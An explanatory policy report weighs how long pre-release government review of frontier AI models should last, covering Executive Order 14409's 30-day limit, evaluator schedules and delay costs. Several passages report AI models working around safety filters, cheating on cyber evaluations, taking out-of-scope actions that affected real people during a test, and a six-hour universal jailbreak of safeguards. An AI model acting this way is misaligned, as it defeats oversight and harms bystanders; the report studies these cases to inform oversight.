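# How long a pre-release review of frontier AI models should last, and what the delay costs in competition

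## What a review window is and what it delays

A review window is a period before the release of a new frontier AI model in which people outside the company that built it can use and test it. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The testers look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon, and for dangerous behaviour by the model itself. In the spring of 2026, an argument over the length of the window reached the White House. A draft executive order would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while the industry, according to SC Media, wanted 14 days. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, set a limit of 30 days.

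Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the US company Anthropic announced in April 2026 but kept from the public, prompted the argument. It could expose flaws in the computer systems of banks, governments and hospitals, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026). People who want a long window worry that once such a model is on general release, meaning any customer can use it, attackers can use it too. Those who want a short window worry about delay, and companies warned the White House that 90 days would be too burdensome for an industry that changes so quickly, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*.

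Anthropic published its test results for Mythos Preview on 7 April and for Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, with Mythos 5 and Opus 5 in between. That is three successors in 147 days, or an average of one every seven weeks. A 90-day review window would be longer than the average interval between models, while a 14-day window would take up less than a third of it. Reviews of successive models can overlap, so a long window need not reduce the number of releases, but each model would be older when it came out.

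### From the last checkpoint to launch

A developer, the company that trains and releases a model, saves copies of it throughout training, called checkpoints or snapshots. Customers normally get the final checkpoint, but testing starts before it exists. In its system card for Mythos Preview, the document that reports its tests of the model, Anthropic described testing several checkpoints and basing its risk assessment on both the release candidates and the trend during training. The company also keeps "helpful-only" versions without safeguards, because refusals make it hard to measure what a model can do.

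Internal deployment begins when staff start using the model in their own work. Anthropic held a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview first, because it worried that the model might damage the company's own systems. It then opened an early version to staff on 24 February, six weeks before it published the system card. Internal deployment also serves as a test. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave its own daily use of the model as the strongest reason for thinking that the model could not yet replace the company's researchers. Monitoring of internal use also revealed rare cases where the model worked around safety filters.

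Meanwhile, other teams build the safeguards. They train the model to refuse some requests, build classifiers that screen requests and answers for misuse, and set up checks on who holds an account. The same model can have different safeguards. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical parameters, but Fable has stricter filters and is open to everyone, while Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos only to users it has vetted.

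Outside testers, or evaluators, come in somewhere along this stretch. Four of them recur in the debate:

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers give it versions with reduced safeguards, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, decides which models are "covered frontier models", the government's label for those with advanced cyber capabilities, and its deputy director wants access to every model on the market, as Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reported.
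- The UK AI Security Institute is the British government's body for testing frontier models.
- METR is an independent research group that studies how far models can work on their own, especially on AI research itself.

What evaluators receive varies widely. METR had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1, including its reasoning, but ran only a few tests of its own. It relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. The number of days of access is therefore a poor measure of a review's depth.

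A developer may give a model to selected organisations, called trusted partners, before its general release. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small group for cyber defence, then added roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries on 2 June, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*. After general release, a company that runs a model on its own computers can still tighten the filters or withdraw the model, but nobody can undo the release of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download.

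The steps overlap in practice. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI gave a limited group access to its model GPT-5.6 in June 2026, it still planned to have human testers attack the model for two more weeks before the full launch.

### What the days are for

A delay before release can give people time to find dangers, strengthen safeguards, or repair the systems that the model could attack. Much of the disagreement over 14, 30 and 90 days arises because people have different purposes in mind. Klaas Meinke, head of AI at the security company Hadrian, told SC Media that 30 days is sufficient because the risks, such as bioweapons and hacking, are known categories, and the evaluations are fairly straightforward once a framework exists. His argument is about finding dangers, but the 90 days in the draft were also meant for repairs. The Pentagon was to use the time to study the models, secure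 its own systems and warn other organisations of flaws, according to the reports collected in ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*. Even if 30 days is enough for the tests, it could be too short for the repairs.

Even the test results are open to doubt. Anthropic admitted in the Mythos Preview system card that late in its evaluation it had discovered oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating what the model could do. As the developer, Anthropic had better access than any outsider is likely to get.

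Developers strengthen safeguards through repeated testing. A tester finds a way around a filter, the developer changes the filter, and someone tests it again. An outside review helps with this only if the findings arrive while the developer can still act on them, so a report delivered on the last day of the window helps only if the developer postpones the launch. Developers can partly make up for a lack of time by starting with broad filters. Anthropic did this with Fable 5.1, accepting that its cyber filters would block some harmless requests, and kept refining them after release.

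Repair falls largely on people who neither built nor tested the model. Mythos Preview could find and exploit "zero-day" vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's maker does not yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers. Someone has to confirm each flaw, tell the maker, write a patch and get it installed. Faster evaluators do not shorten most of that work, though good safeguards make it less urgent while they work. Defenders also need the model, or at least its findings, before attackers have it. According to WIRED, the government has exclusive early access to the model for the 30 days, so a software company without access would depend on officials or the developer to pass on what they find.

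### Setting the clock

The length of a review window means little unless its terms specify what starts the clock, what stops it, what the developer may do during the review, and what happens after a bad result.

The review window could start when the developer hands over any working checkpoint, or only when it hands over the one it means to release. An early start delays the developer less, but the evaluators then study a model that may still change. White House officials seem to prefer a late start. In August they encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). With a late start, if the evaluators find something serious and the developer retrains the model, somebody has to decide whether the window restarts for the new checkpoint.

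A review window could end when a set number of days has passed, when the evaluators finish, or when someone else gets the model. The June order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets a period of up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners", though news reports generally described it as 30 days before public release. Public release usually comes after the partner phase, so the wait for the open market can be longer than the window, as lawyers pointed out in Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. The 30 days are a maximum, so the government can finish sooner.

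During the review, the developer's staff might be free to keep using the model, training it, working on the filters and showing it to partners, or they might have to leave it alone. The administration has a framework for carrying out the order but has not published it. Axios reported that employees would have limited access to a model during the 30 days, and that the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. If the limit covers the developer's own engineers, it would interfere with the internal use and safeguard work that fill the last weeks before a launch. Access for testers abroad is also unsettled. People involved in the May negotiations were already unsure whether a company could share a model with allied governments during a 90-day US window, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Conner (2026),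 in *The Many Open Questions*, still listed this as unresolved in October.

A bad result might lead to private advice, a request to wait, a release to partners only, or a ban. The order creates no licence, and a developer can decline to hand over its model, but it cannot refuse the label that the NSA assigns using a classified benchmark, as Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, complained in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026). The government also has powers outside the order. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models out of public use. Conner argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, an advocacy group, that this made the scheme voluntary in name only. Whether or not he is right about the administration's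 motives, a developer that fears such a step will probably treat the window as binding.

### Added delay

The length of a review window is different from the delay it adds. The added delay is the number of days by which review pushes back the release date, and it depends on how much the window overlaps with work the developer had to do anyway.

Take an illustrative case with invented numbers. A developer has its final checkpoint and needs 21 more days for its own tests, safeguards and launch preparations. If a 30-day window opens at once and the two run in parallel, the model comes out on day 30 instead of day 21, and the developer loses 9 days. If the window opens only after the developer has finished, the model comes out on day 51, and the developer loses all 30. More generally, if the developer needs *d* days after the final checkpoint, and a window of *w* days opens *s* days after that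 checkpoint, then

added delay = max(0, *s* + *w* − *d*).

| Length of window | Added delay if run in parallel (*s* = 0) | Added delay if run in sequence (*s* = 21) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0 days | 14 days |
| 30 days | 9 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 69 days | 90 days |

On these numbers, a 30-day window run in parallel delays release by 9 days, less than a 14-day window run in sequence. A company that bargains only over the number of days may therefore be bargaining over the wrong thing. The developer could eliminate the 9-day delay by opening the window 9 days before the final checkpoint is ready (*s* = −9), but the evaluators would then begin on a model slightly different from the one it will sell. Overlap helps much less with a 90-day window, because the developer has only 21 days of its own work to do during the review.

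The calculation assumes that the developer works at full speed during the review. Limits on staff access would slow that work and bring the parallel case closer to the sequential one. The calculation also leaves out the time needed to fix any flaws the evaluators find. If they report a serious flaw on day 25 in the parallel case and the repair takes 10 days, the model comes out on day 35, which is 14 days late instead of 9. Whether to attribute the extra 5 days to the review is debatable, since without it the developer would have had to find and fix the flaw itself or would have released the model with the flaw.

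### Access before there was a number

Outside testing began without a fixed length. In November 2023, at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England, a group of governments and leading AI companies agreed that governments should help test new frontier models before and after release. Britain launched its institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, at the same time. In August 2024 CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their major new models before and after public release. The announcement specified no number of days. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* describes the agreements as voluntary arrangements for limited safety testing. Both companies have since opened their models to testing before release, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank.

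Under arrangements of this kind, the developer largely controlled the timing. It could fit the testing into its own schedule and add little or no delay, but the evaluators were not guaranteed a minimum amount of time. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the three companies signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026 that built on the earlier ones and provided for tests in classified environments. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) cited a person familiar with the matter as saying that CAISI soon had to take the announcement down because the White House was still working out its order. The order, which appeared in June, specified a number of days for review and gave CAISI no role.

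## What rules and proposals say about the number of days

### Section 3 of the executive order

The 30-day limit is in section 3 of Executive Order 14409. That section directed the Treasury, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, to set up a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework within 60 days. The benchmark measures "advanced cyber capabilities", and the NSA's director decides which models count as covered frontier models. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies, give the government access to it, and help choose the trusted partners that get early access. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, has only a consultative role.

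The 30 days come before release to "other trusted partners". The word "other" means that the government is also a trusted partner, and it gets access 30 days before the rest. Press accounts that count the 30 days back from public release, such as Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), are mistaken, according to Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026).

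The partners' early access could delay general release by months. The order does not specify how long that access lasts or on what terms anyone else gets the model. If the government takes its 30 days and the partners then spend 60 days repairing their systems, general release comes 90 days after the handover. Just Security raised the possibility that some models might never go further than the government and a few partners, though that is an extreme reading, and the partner phase could also be short. Neither the order nor the May draft limits the total number of days before general release, since the draft's 90 days also came before the partner phase.

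The order sets no deadline for the NSA to decide whether a model is covered. A developer can ask while it is still training the model, so only a slow answer would add delay. The decision depends only on cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

The White House order also gives no reason for the 30 days and doesn't list what the evaluators should do in that time. It sets a 30-day deadline for five of the six tasks it gives agencies to improve the government's own cyber defences, so the number may simply have been a familiar round figure.

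### From 90 days to 30

Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces in full the leaked draft that Trump was due to sign on 21 May. The draft's access clause is nearly identical to the final one, with 90 days instead of 30. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, compared the two texts and found only one other notable difference, a slightly larger role for the Secretary of Commerce. The May draft already rejected mandatory licensing in the same words as the final order, although the law firm Akin, in *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*, listed that rejection and the shorter period as signs of a lighter touch than in earlier drafts.

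Officials had spent weeks negotiating the draft and had briefed the leading companies on it. At least two of those companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had indicated they favoured the voluntary vetting system, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). That is some evidence that they could accept a 90-day limit, though not that they thought 90 days was the right length.

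*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that the White House called off the signing about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the invited executives were already on their way to Washington. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had spoken to the president, and Axios reported that Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had too. Sacks reportedly argued that AI companies were already cooperating with the government, that a federal review could slow them down and give China an edge, and that a voluntary framework might later become mandatory.

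Trump himself made the China argument, telling reporters that the United States had "a very substantial lead" and that the order "could have been a blocker" (Mitchell, 2026, *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*). One of Axios' sources instead attributed the delay mainly to Trump's dislike of regulation. According to Gizmodo, Politico heard another explanation, that the heads of the AI companies could not attend and would have sent deputies.

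Trump also faced pressure to sign the order. Steve Bannon, a longtime ally, and more than 60 other conservatives had asked him for mandatory tests of advanced models, and a group in the administration that reportedly included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the order. According to WIRED, senior aides persuaded Trump that he could not put off a framework indefinitely, and he approved the revised text on the evening of 1 June. A source quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credited Sacks with securing both the 30-day period and a voluntary scheme, which some people had wanted to make mandatory. Since the May draft was already voluntary, the shorter period was the main change to the text that Sacks could claim.

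Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the order "a minor win for the tech industry". He thought Sacks had succeeded in delaying the order but had lost overall, because Trump then signed practically the same document. Of the objections Sacks reportedly made, only the one about slowing companies down depends much on the number of days. A voluntary scheme, for example, can become mandatory as easily at 30 days as at 90.

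The request for 14 days is the hardest of the three positions to assess, because BGR attributed it to "some industry officials" and gave neither their names nor their reasons. It may have been a careful estimate of how long tests take, or a starting point for negotiating down from 90 days.

### Whether anyone did the sums

Each number of days had some reasoning behind it, but the public accounts of the negotiations contain no calculation for any of them. The case for 90 days was based on the time needed for repairs, but calculating that time would require estimating how many flaws a model was likely to expose and how quickly the people responsible could fix them. The case for 30 days was mainly that 90 days was too long.

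The argument about China has the same gap. A delay threatens the American lead only if it is long compared with that lead, and Trump did not say how large he thought the lead was. The effect also depends on whether the review delays the development of the next model or only the sale of the current one. A company that can keep using its new model internally loses sales during the review but may lose little research time. None of the reported arguments against the draft distinguishes between these two kinds of delay.

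Frazier and Rozenshtein, both law professors, came closer to weighing the drawbacks against the benefits. They accepted that 90 days was "a real cost in a fast-moving race", because a company that takes part releases its model later than one that does not. They also doubted that CAISI had the staff to review every model that might arrive in that time. They cited a count by Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, of six releases in a recent three-month period. They still thought the threat to cybersecurity justified these drawbacks, but granted that reasonable people could disagree.

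Chilson's count allows a rough calculation of what each length would mean for the evaluators. Six models in 90 days is one every 15 days. If every model stays under review for the full window, the average number of models under review at any time is the length of the window divided by 15:

| Length of window | Average number of models under review |
|---|---|
| 14 days | about 1 |
| 30 days | 2 |
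| 90 days | 6 |

This argument against long windows is weaker than it looks, because a longer window takes more staff only if evaluators use the extra time to do more tests, though extra testing may be the reason for having one. Suppose the tests on each model take 200 days of one person's time. Six models then take 1,200 person-days whether evaluators have 90 days for each model or 14. A 14-day window needs 14 or 15 people on a single model at once, all of them ready when it arrives. With a 90-day window, a smaller team can work on several models in parallel and absorb a rush of releases.

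### The unpublished framework

The administration had finished the framework by 3 August, when an official confirmed this to CBS News without giving details (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The next day the White House went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. They agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The administration had still not published the framework by 13 October, when Conner described what remained unknown. Outsiders therefore know of it only through people who attended the meetings or heard about them.

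By these accounts, the review period is still 30 days, but the definition of a covered frontier model seems to have changed. Axios reported that it now means a closed-source model (one whose parameters the developer keeps private) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". National security risks could include biological weapons, which the order's test of cyber capabilities does not cover. A mixed group of officials would carry out the review, not a single agency. If the officials have different specialities, each may want separate tests within the same 30 days.

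It is unclear from the reports whether the 30 days end when the partner phase starts, as in the order, or at general release. Nolan took the reported limit on employees' access to mean that a company's own staff could not freely use the model during the review. On that reading, the scheme would also cover internal deployment, which many earlier proposals overlooked.

The most contested choice is the exclusion of open-weight models. The framework reportedly states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, make many of the best open models, and a voluntary American scheme has little influence over them anyway. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said of Moonshot's and Alibaba's models, "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi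 K3 or Qwen". He sees restrictions on the use of Chinese models as a separate fight over access and government purchasing.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, an AI adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that the exclusion could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". The worry is that the delay would slow only some competitors. If closed American models wait 30 days and open Chinese ones do not, the Chinese companies gain up to 30 days in the market. American open-weight developers would gain the same advantage, but according to Nolan, some fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval.

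Excluding open-weight models is hard to defend on safety grounds. Nobody can undo the release of an open-weight model, so a review beforehand matters more for it than for a closed one. According to Mitchell, officials told the companies at the August meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models.

According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, a coalition of groups on the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, and open-source developers were mostly absent from the preview. A start-up that has not seen the framework cannot tell whether its next model will qualify, so it cannot build 30 days of review into its schedule, as its larger rivals can.

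### The dispute over licensing

Section 3 of the order says that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". People who followed the order closely disagree about how much this statement matters.

Some analysts accept that the order is voluntary, based on its text and earlier practice. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes model sharing as purely voluntary and the order as largely an extension of CAISI's existing agreements to more agencies. A legal argument also supports this reading. Just Security noted that the administration would have needed a statute to impose a licence, and that the courts would quickly have blocked any attempt to do so by executive order alone.

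The opposing case rests mainly on what happened after the order. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on 26 June, treats the order as the start of an involuntary licensing system. By then the government had forced Anthropic's Fable off the market and asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. The paper's main complaint is that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Fortune that the administration was heading for something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than its predecessor's rules. The Center for American Progress, on the other side of American politics, shares this view of the scheme. It conceded that the action against Anthropic's models might have been legitimate, but objected that one president could decide such things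 in secret.

Both descriptions can be accurate, because the scheme is formally voluntary but the White House order doesn't protect a developer that declines from the government's other powers. The disclaimer covers only section 3. Section 5 preserves whatever other powers agencies have by law, which would include the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic. Section 5 also prevents anyone from using the order to assert a right in court, so a developer could not sue under it if officials kept a model for 45 days or punished the company for declining a review.

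Both June cases came before August, so neither shows what would happen to a company that refused a review under the finished framework. A developer that openly declined a review and then released its model would provide better evidence. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, takes a position between the two camps. It treats the disclaimer as a firm rejection of "an FDA for AI" (the FDA approves medicines in the United States), but notes that the classified benchmark is exactly what a mandatory system would need.

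If the scheme is voluntary, a developer has agreed to at most 30 days of review. If it works as a licence, the review lasts until officials are satisfied, so the written limit offers little assurance. Companies that argued for 30 days instead of 90 would then have gained a shorter limit but not much control over the actual delay.

### Europe, the states and Congress

Developers can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories undertake to give the teams that evaluate their models, which may be the developer's own staff, adequate time to design, run and analyse the tests. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. That is four weeks, very close to the American 30 days, but the European figure is a suggested minimum while the American one is a maximum. Giving evaluators a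 model for three days would be within the American order's limit but far below the European guideline.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are transparency laws and set no period for pre-release review. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company supported them because disclosure would produce the evidence for better-targeted rules later. In California, a developer can publish its report on a new model on the day of release. Both laws set deadlines for reporting serious safety incidents after they occur, generally 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

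Amodei now thinks transparency is not enough. Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 would require a qualified third party to test every model above a threshold of computing power for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that presented unacceptable risks. Amodei compared this with the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. He set no number of days, perhaps because an aircraft may fly only once it meets the standard, however long that takes. The proposal is stricter than the order about what happens after a bad result, and it gives developers less certainty about how long they will wait.

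OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. It published its own policy paper on the day of the order, and one of its executives told Politico that it planned to press for mandatory evaluations, Just Security reported. Just Security attributes this to the advantage large companies gain from rules that they help write and that smaller rivals struggle to meet. That may be so, but a safety requirement can benefit a company and still be worth having.

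In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would put oversight of frontier models under a civilian-led federal framework. Nolan quotes Lori Trahan, one of its House sponsors, as arguing that this work should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus". Her argument is about who reviews the models, not for how long. Trahan and Jay Obernolte also released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. It would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, a provision that has drawn much of the controversy, according to Akin.

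| Text | Length of review before release | What triggers it | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 draft order | Up to 90 days before release to trusted partners | NSA label based on cyber capabilities | No penalty or power to block release in the text |
| Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | NSA label based on cyber capabilities | No penalty or power to block release in the text |
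| August 2026 framework, as reported | 30 days | Closed model, state-of-the-art, with national security risks | Not public |
| EU Code of Practice | No fixed window; at least 20 business days suggested for evaluations | Model with "systemic risk" under the AI Act | Developer must judge the risks acceptable before it goes ahead |
| California SB 53 | None | Model trained with very large computing power | Published report; fines for violations |
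| New York RAISE Act | None | Model trained with very large computing power | Published safety plan; fines for violations |
| Anthropic's proposal, as Amodei described it | No number of days given | Computing power above a threshold | Government can block or reverse release |

The number of days in the American order fell from 90 to 30 in the twelve days between the cancelled signing and the actual one. Accounts of that period mention phone calls, a letter from conservatives and a meeting with the president, but no new estimate of how long it takes to test a model or patch a bank's software. The 30-day figure is good evidence of what the White House and Sacks could both accept at the start of June, but very weak evidence that 30 days is enough or that 14 would have been too few. That depends on how quickly evaluators and defenders can work.

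## How long testing takes and what more time finds

In November 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took four days to run its hardest cyber test on a new OpenAI model. AISI had spent five months building the test, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). A review takes days if the evaluator already has a finished test, but if the evaluator still has to design one, it takes longer than any review period discussed in Washington.

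### Building a test and running it

Zero Energy is a simulated company network that a model has to break into without human help. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it has no weak path planted for models to find, and its security controls are stronger, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra still broke in on all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards off, and despite five months of preparation, a setup error gave them more access at the start than AISI had intended.

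The runs were cheap. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At the median price, all 12 runs by the newer model would cost about $2,000. One after another they would have taken more than four days, so AISI must have run several at once. Extra parallel runs cost more money but add hardly any calendar time, so this part of a review takes at least roughly as long as the slowest run.

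Evaluators have to build a test before the review window opens, and the finished test may not stay useful for long. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an earlier AISI network with 32 steps. AISI recorded three successes in ten attempts. By November, a model had also completed AISI's hardest network. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

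AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can finish with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, and later models improved even faster, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If the trend holds, this length will double while AISI builds one network like Zero Energy. Evaluators therefore have to build tests for models that do not exist yet, which requires steady funding between reviews. A longer review of each model does little to help.

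### What sets the length of each kind of test

Automated benchmarks are sets of questions or small tasks that a program marks. They are usually the quickest tests because their length depends mostly on computing power. An evaluator can also accept the developer's scores instead of running the tests, as METR largely did for Mythos 5.1. But benchmarks also stop being useful soonest. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have "saturated", meaning that models score too close to the top for the tests to distinguish them, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the company's document of that name.

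Testing models on long agentic tasks, in which a model works alone with software tools for hours, takes longer, partly because evaluators have to decide how much computing to allow. AISI found that raising the cap changes the measured capability, so a tester who stops early to save time may underestimate the model. On The Last Ones, AISI gave the leading models ten attempts each, with up to 100 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt.

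Testing also takes time because someone has to read what the model did. A score alone doesn't show whether a model solved the task or cheated, and in July AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A single run can produce far more text than a person can read. AISI has released a tool called Transect that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and choose what to check. Such tools speed up the reading, but evaluators still have to judge the doubtful cases.

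Detecting rare behaviour also takes many runs. If a model misbehaves in a share *p* of its runs, the chance of seeing nothing wrong in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that, during an AISI cyber test, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or about 21%. With only ten runs, AISI would have had roughly a one-in-ten chance of missing the problem. Evaluators need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing something that happens once in a thousand runs. They can do these runs in parallel, but they still have 3,000 transcripts to check.

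How long experts take to test safeguards depends on the hours they work and on what counts as finished. A universal jailbreak is a method that gets past safeguards for many different harmful requests. AISI's experts needed six hours to develop one against the cyber protections of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (The Decoder covered the tests in *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*). Showing that no weaknesses remain could take forever, so the developer has to decide when to stop looking.

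OpenAI spent "multiple weeks" looking for and fixing weaknesses in GPT-5.6, and used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated attacks, according to its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). That much computing takes about three days on 10,000 chips and 29 days on 1,000, so an outside evaluator with 1,000 chips could use up a 30-day window on automated attacks alone. Human testers from outside the company continued their work during the limited release.

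Tests of whether a model helps novices with biology vary more in length than other tests. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with the model's help and some with only the internet. Laboratory work is slower because people have to learn the techniques and cell cultures take days to grow. In a trial run by the research group Active Site from June to August 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to making a virus. The trial found no significant difference between those who had AI models and those who had only the internet. By the time the group published the results in 2026, developers had replaced the models it had tested.

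Audits for deception test whether a model hides what it can do or behaves worse when it thinks nobody is checking. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting staff use it. METR spent four weeks, from 16 February to 16 March 2026, assessing the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* on 19 May, 64 days after the assessment ended and 92 days after it began.

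Even a review of a written argument can take a month. On 11 February, Anthropic sent METR its argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage the company's work. It sent a revised version on 3 March, and METR (2026) published its review on 12 March, 29 days after the first version arrived. Reviewers in such cases spend their time weighing the argument, questioning the company and settling what can be made public, and faster computers help little with these tasks.

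### A schedule for one model

These durations are enough for a rough schedule. Suppose the developer hands over its final checkpoint on day 1, in one version with safeguards and one without. Suppose also that the tests already exist and each has its own team.

| Work | Days | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmarks | 1–3 | Assumption |
| Simulated networks, running | 1–4 | AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra |
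| Simulated networks, reading the transcripts | 5–11 | Assumption |
| Short biology study, with marking | 1–10 | Two days of work by participants; the rest is assumption |
| Long agentic tasks, with analysis | 1–14 | METR's ten business days with Mythos 5.1 |
| Audit for deception | 1–14 | Assumption, between Anthropic's 24 hours and METR's four weeks |
| Expert attacks on safeguards | 1–14 | The two further weeks OpenAI planned for GPT-5.6 |
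| Developer repairs the safeguards | 15–19 | Assumption |
| Experts attack the repaired safeguards | 20–24 | Assumption |
| Evaluators write up their findings | 25–28 | Assumption |

The review takes at least 28 days. Safeguard testing determines this minimum, because the safeguards can be repaired and retested only after the first round of attacks. The benchmark and network tests don't affect it, because they finish well before the experts do. With *k* rounds of repair, the review takes 18 + 10*k* days.

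A 14-day window is long enough to run every test in the first pass, but too short to write up the results or retest a repair. A 30-day window allows one round of repair, with two days to spare. A 90-day window allows seven rounds, or a two-month laboratory trial if the organisers have already recruited the participants.

Two spare days are too few if the evaluators find something that the developer can correct only by retraining the model. The earlier results then no longer count, and the first pass has to start again. Even if the retraining takes only five days, the review takes 14 + 5 + 14 + 4 = 37 days. A second check of the results would also use up the spare days. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposed that independent research centres check the government's assessments under the June order. Liu granted that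 this would take extra time but did not estimate how much.

The schedule also assumes plenty of staff. One small team doing all this work in sequence would need 66 days for the first pass and 80 for the whole review, so an agency that asks for 90 days may lack staff more than time.

Most of the rows are wholly or partly assumptions, so the total could easily be off by a week in either direction. Its match with the 20 business days in the EU Code of Practice therefore means little. The order of the work is more certain than how long it takes, and a review just long enough for the tests leaves no time to show that a fix works.

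### What evaluators have said about their deadlines

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the testing of new models from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with the o3 model. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months of testing.

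OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that it tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. METR wrote that it had examined o3 before release "in a relatively short time" and that it expected more effort to draw out higher performance from the model.

Both sides were partly right, and later developments support OpenAI on automated testing. An automated run can now cost $168 and finish overnight, which would have seemed strange to the people who tested GPT-4. But automation helps less with problems like the one that took two months to discover, because someone first has to think of looking for them. The episode provides little evidence about whether 30 days is enough in 2026, since both the models and the tests have changed so much.

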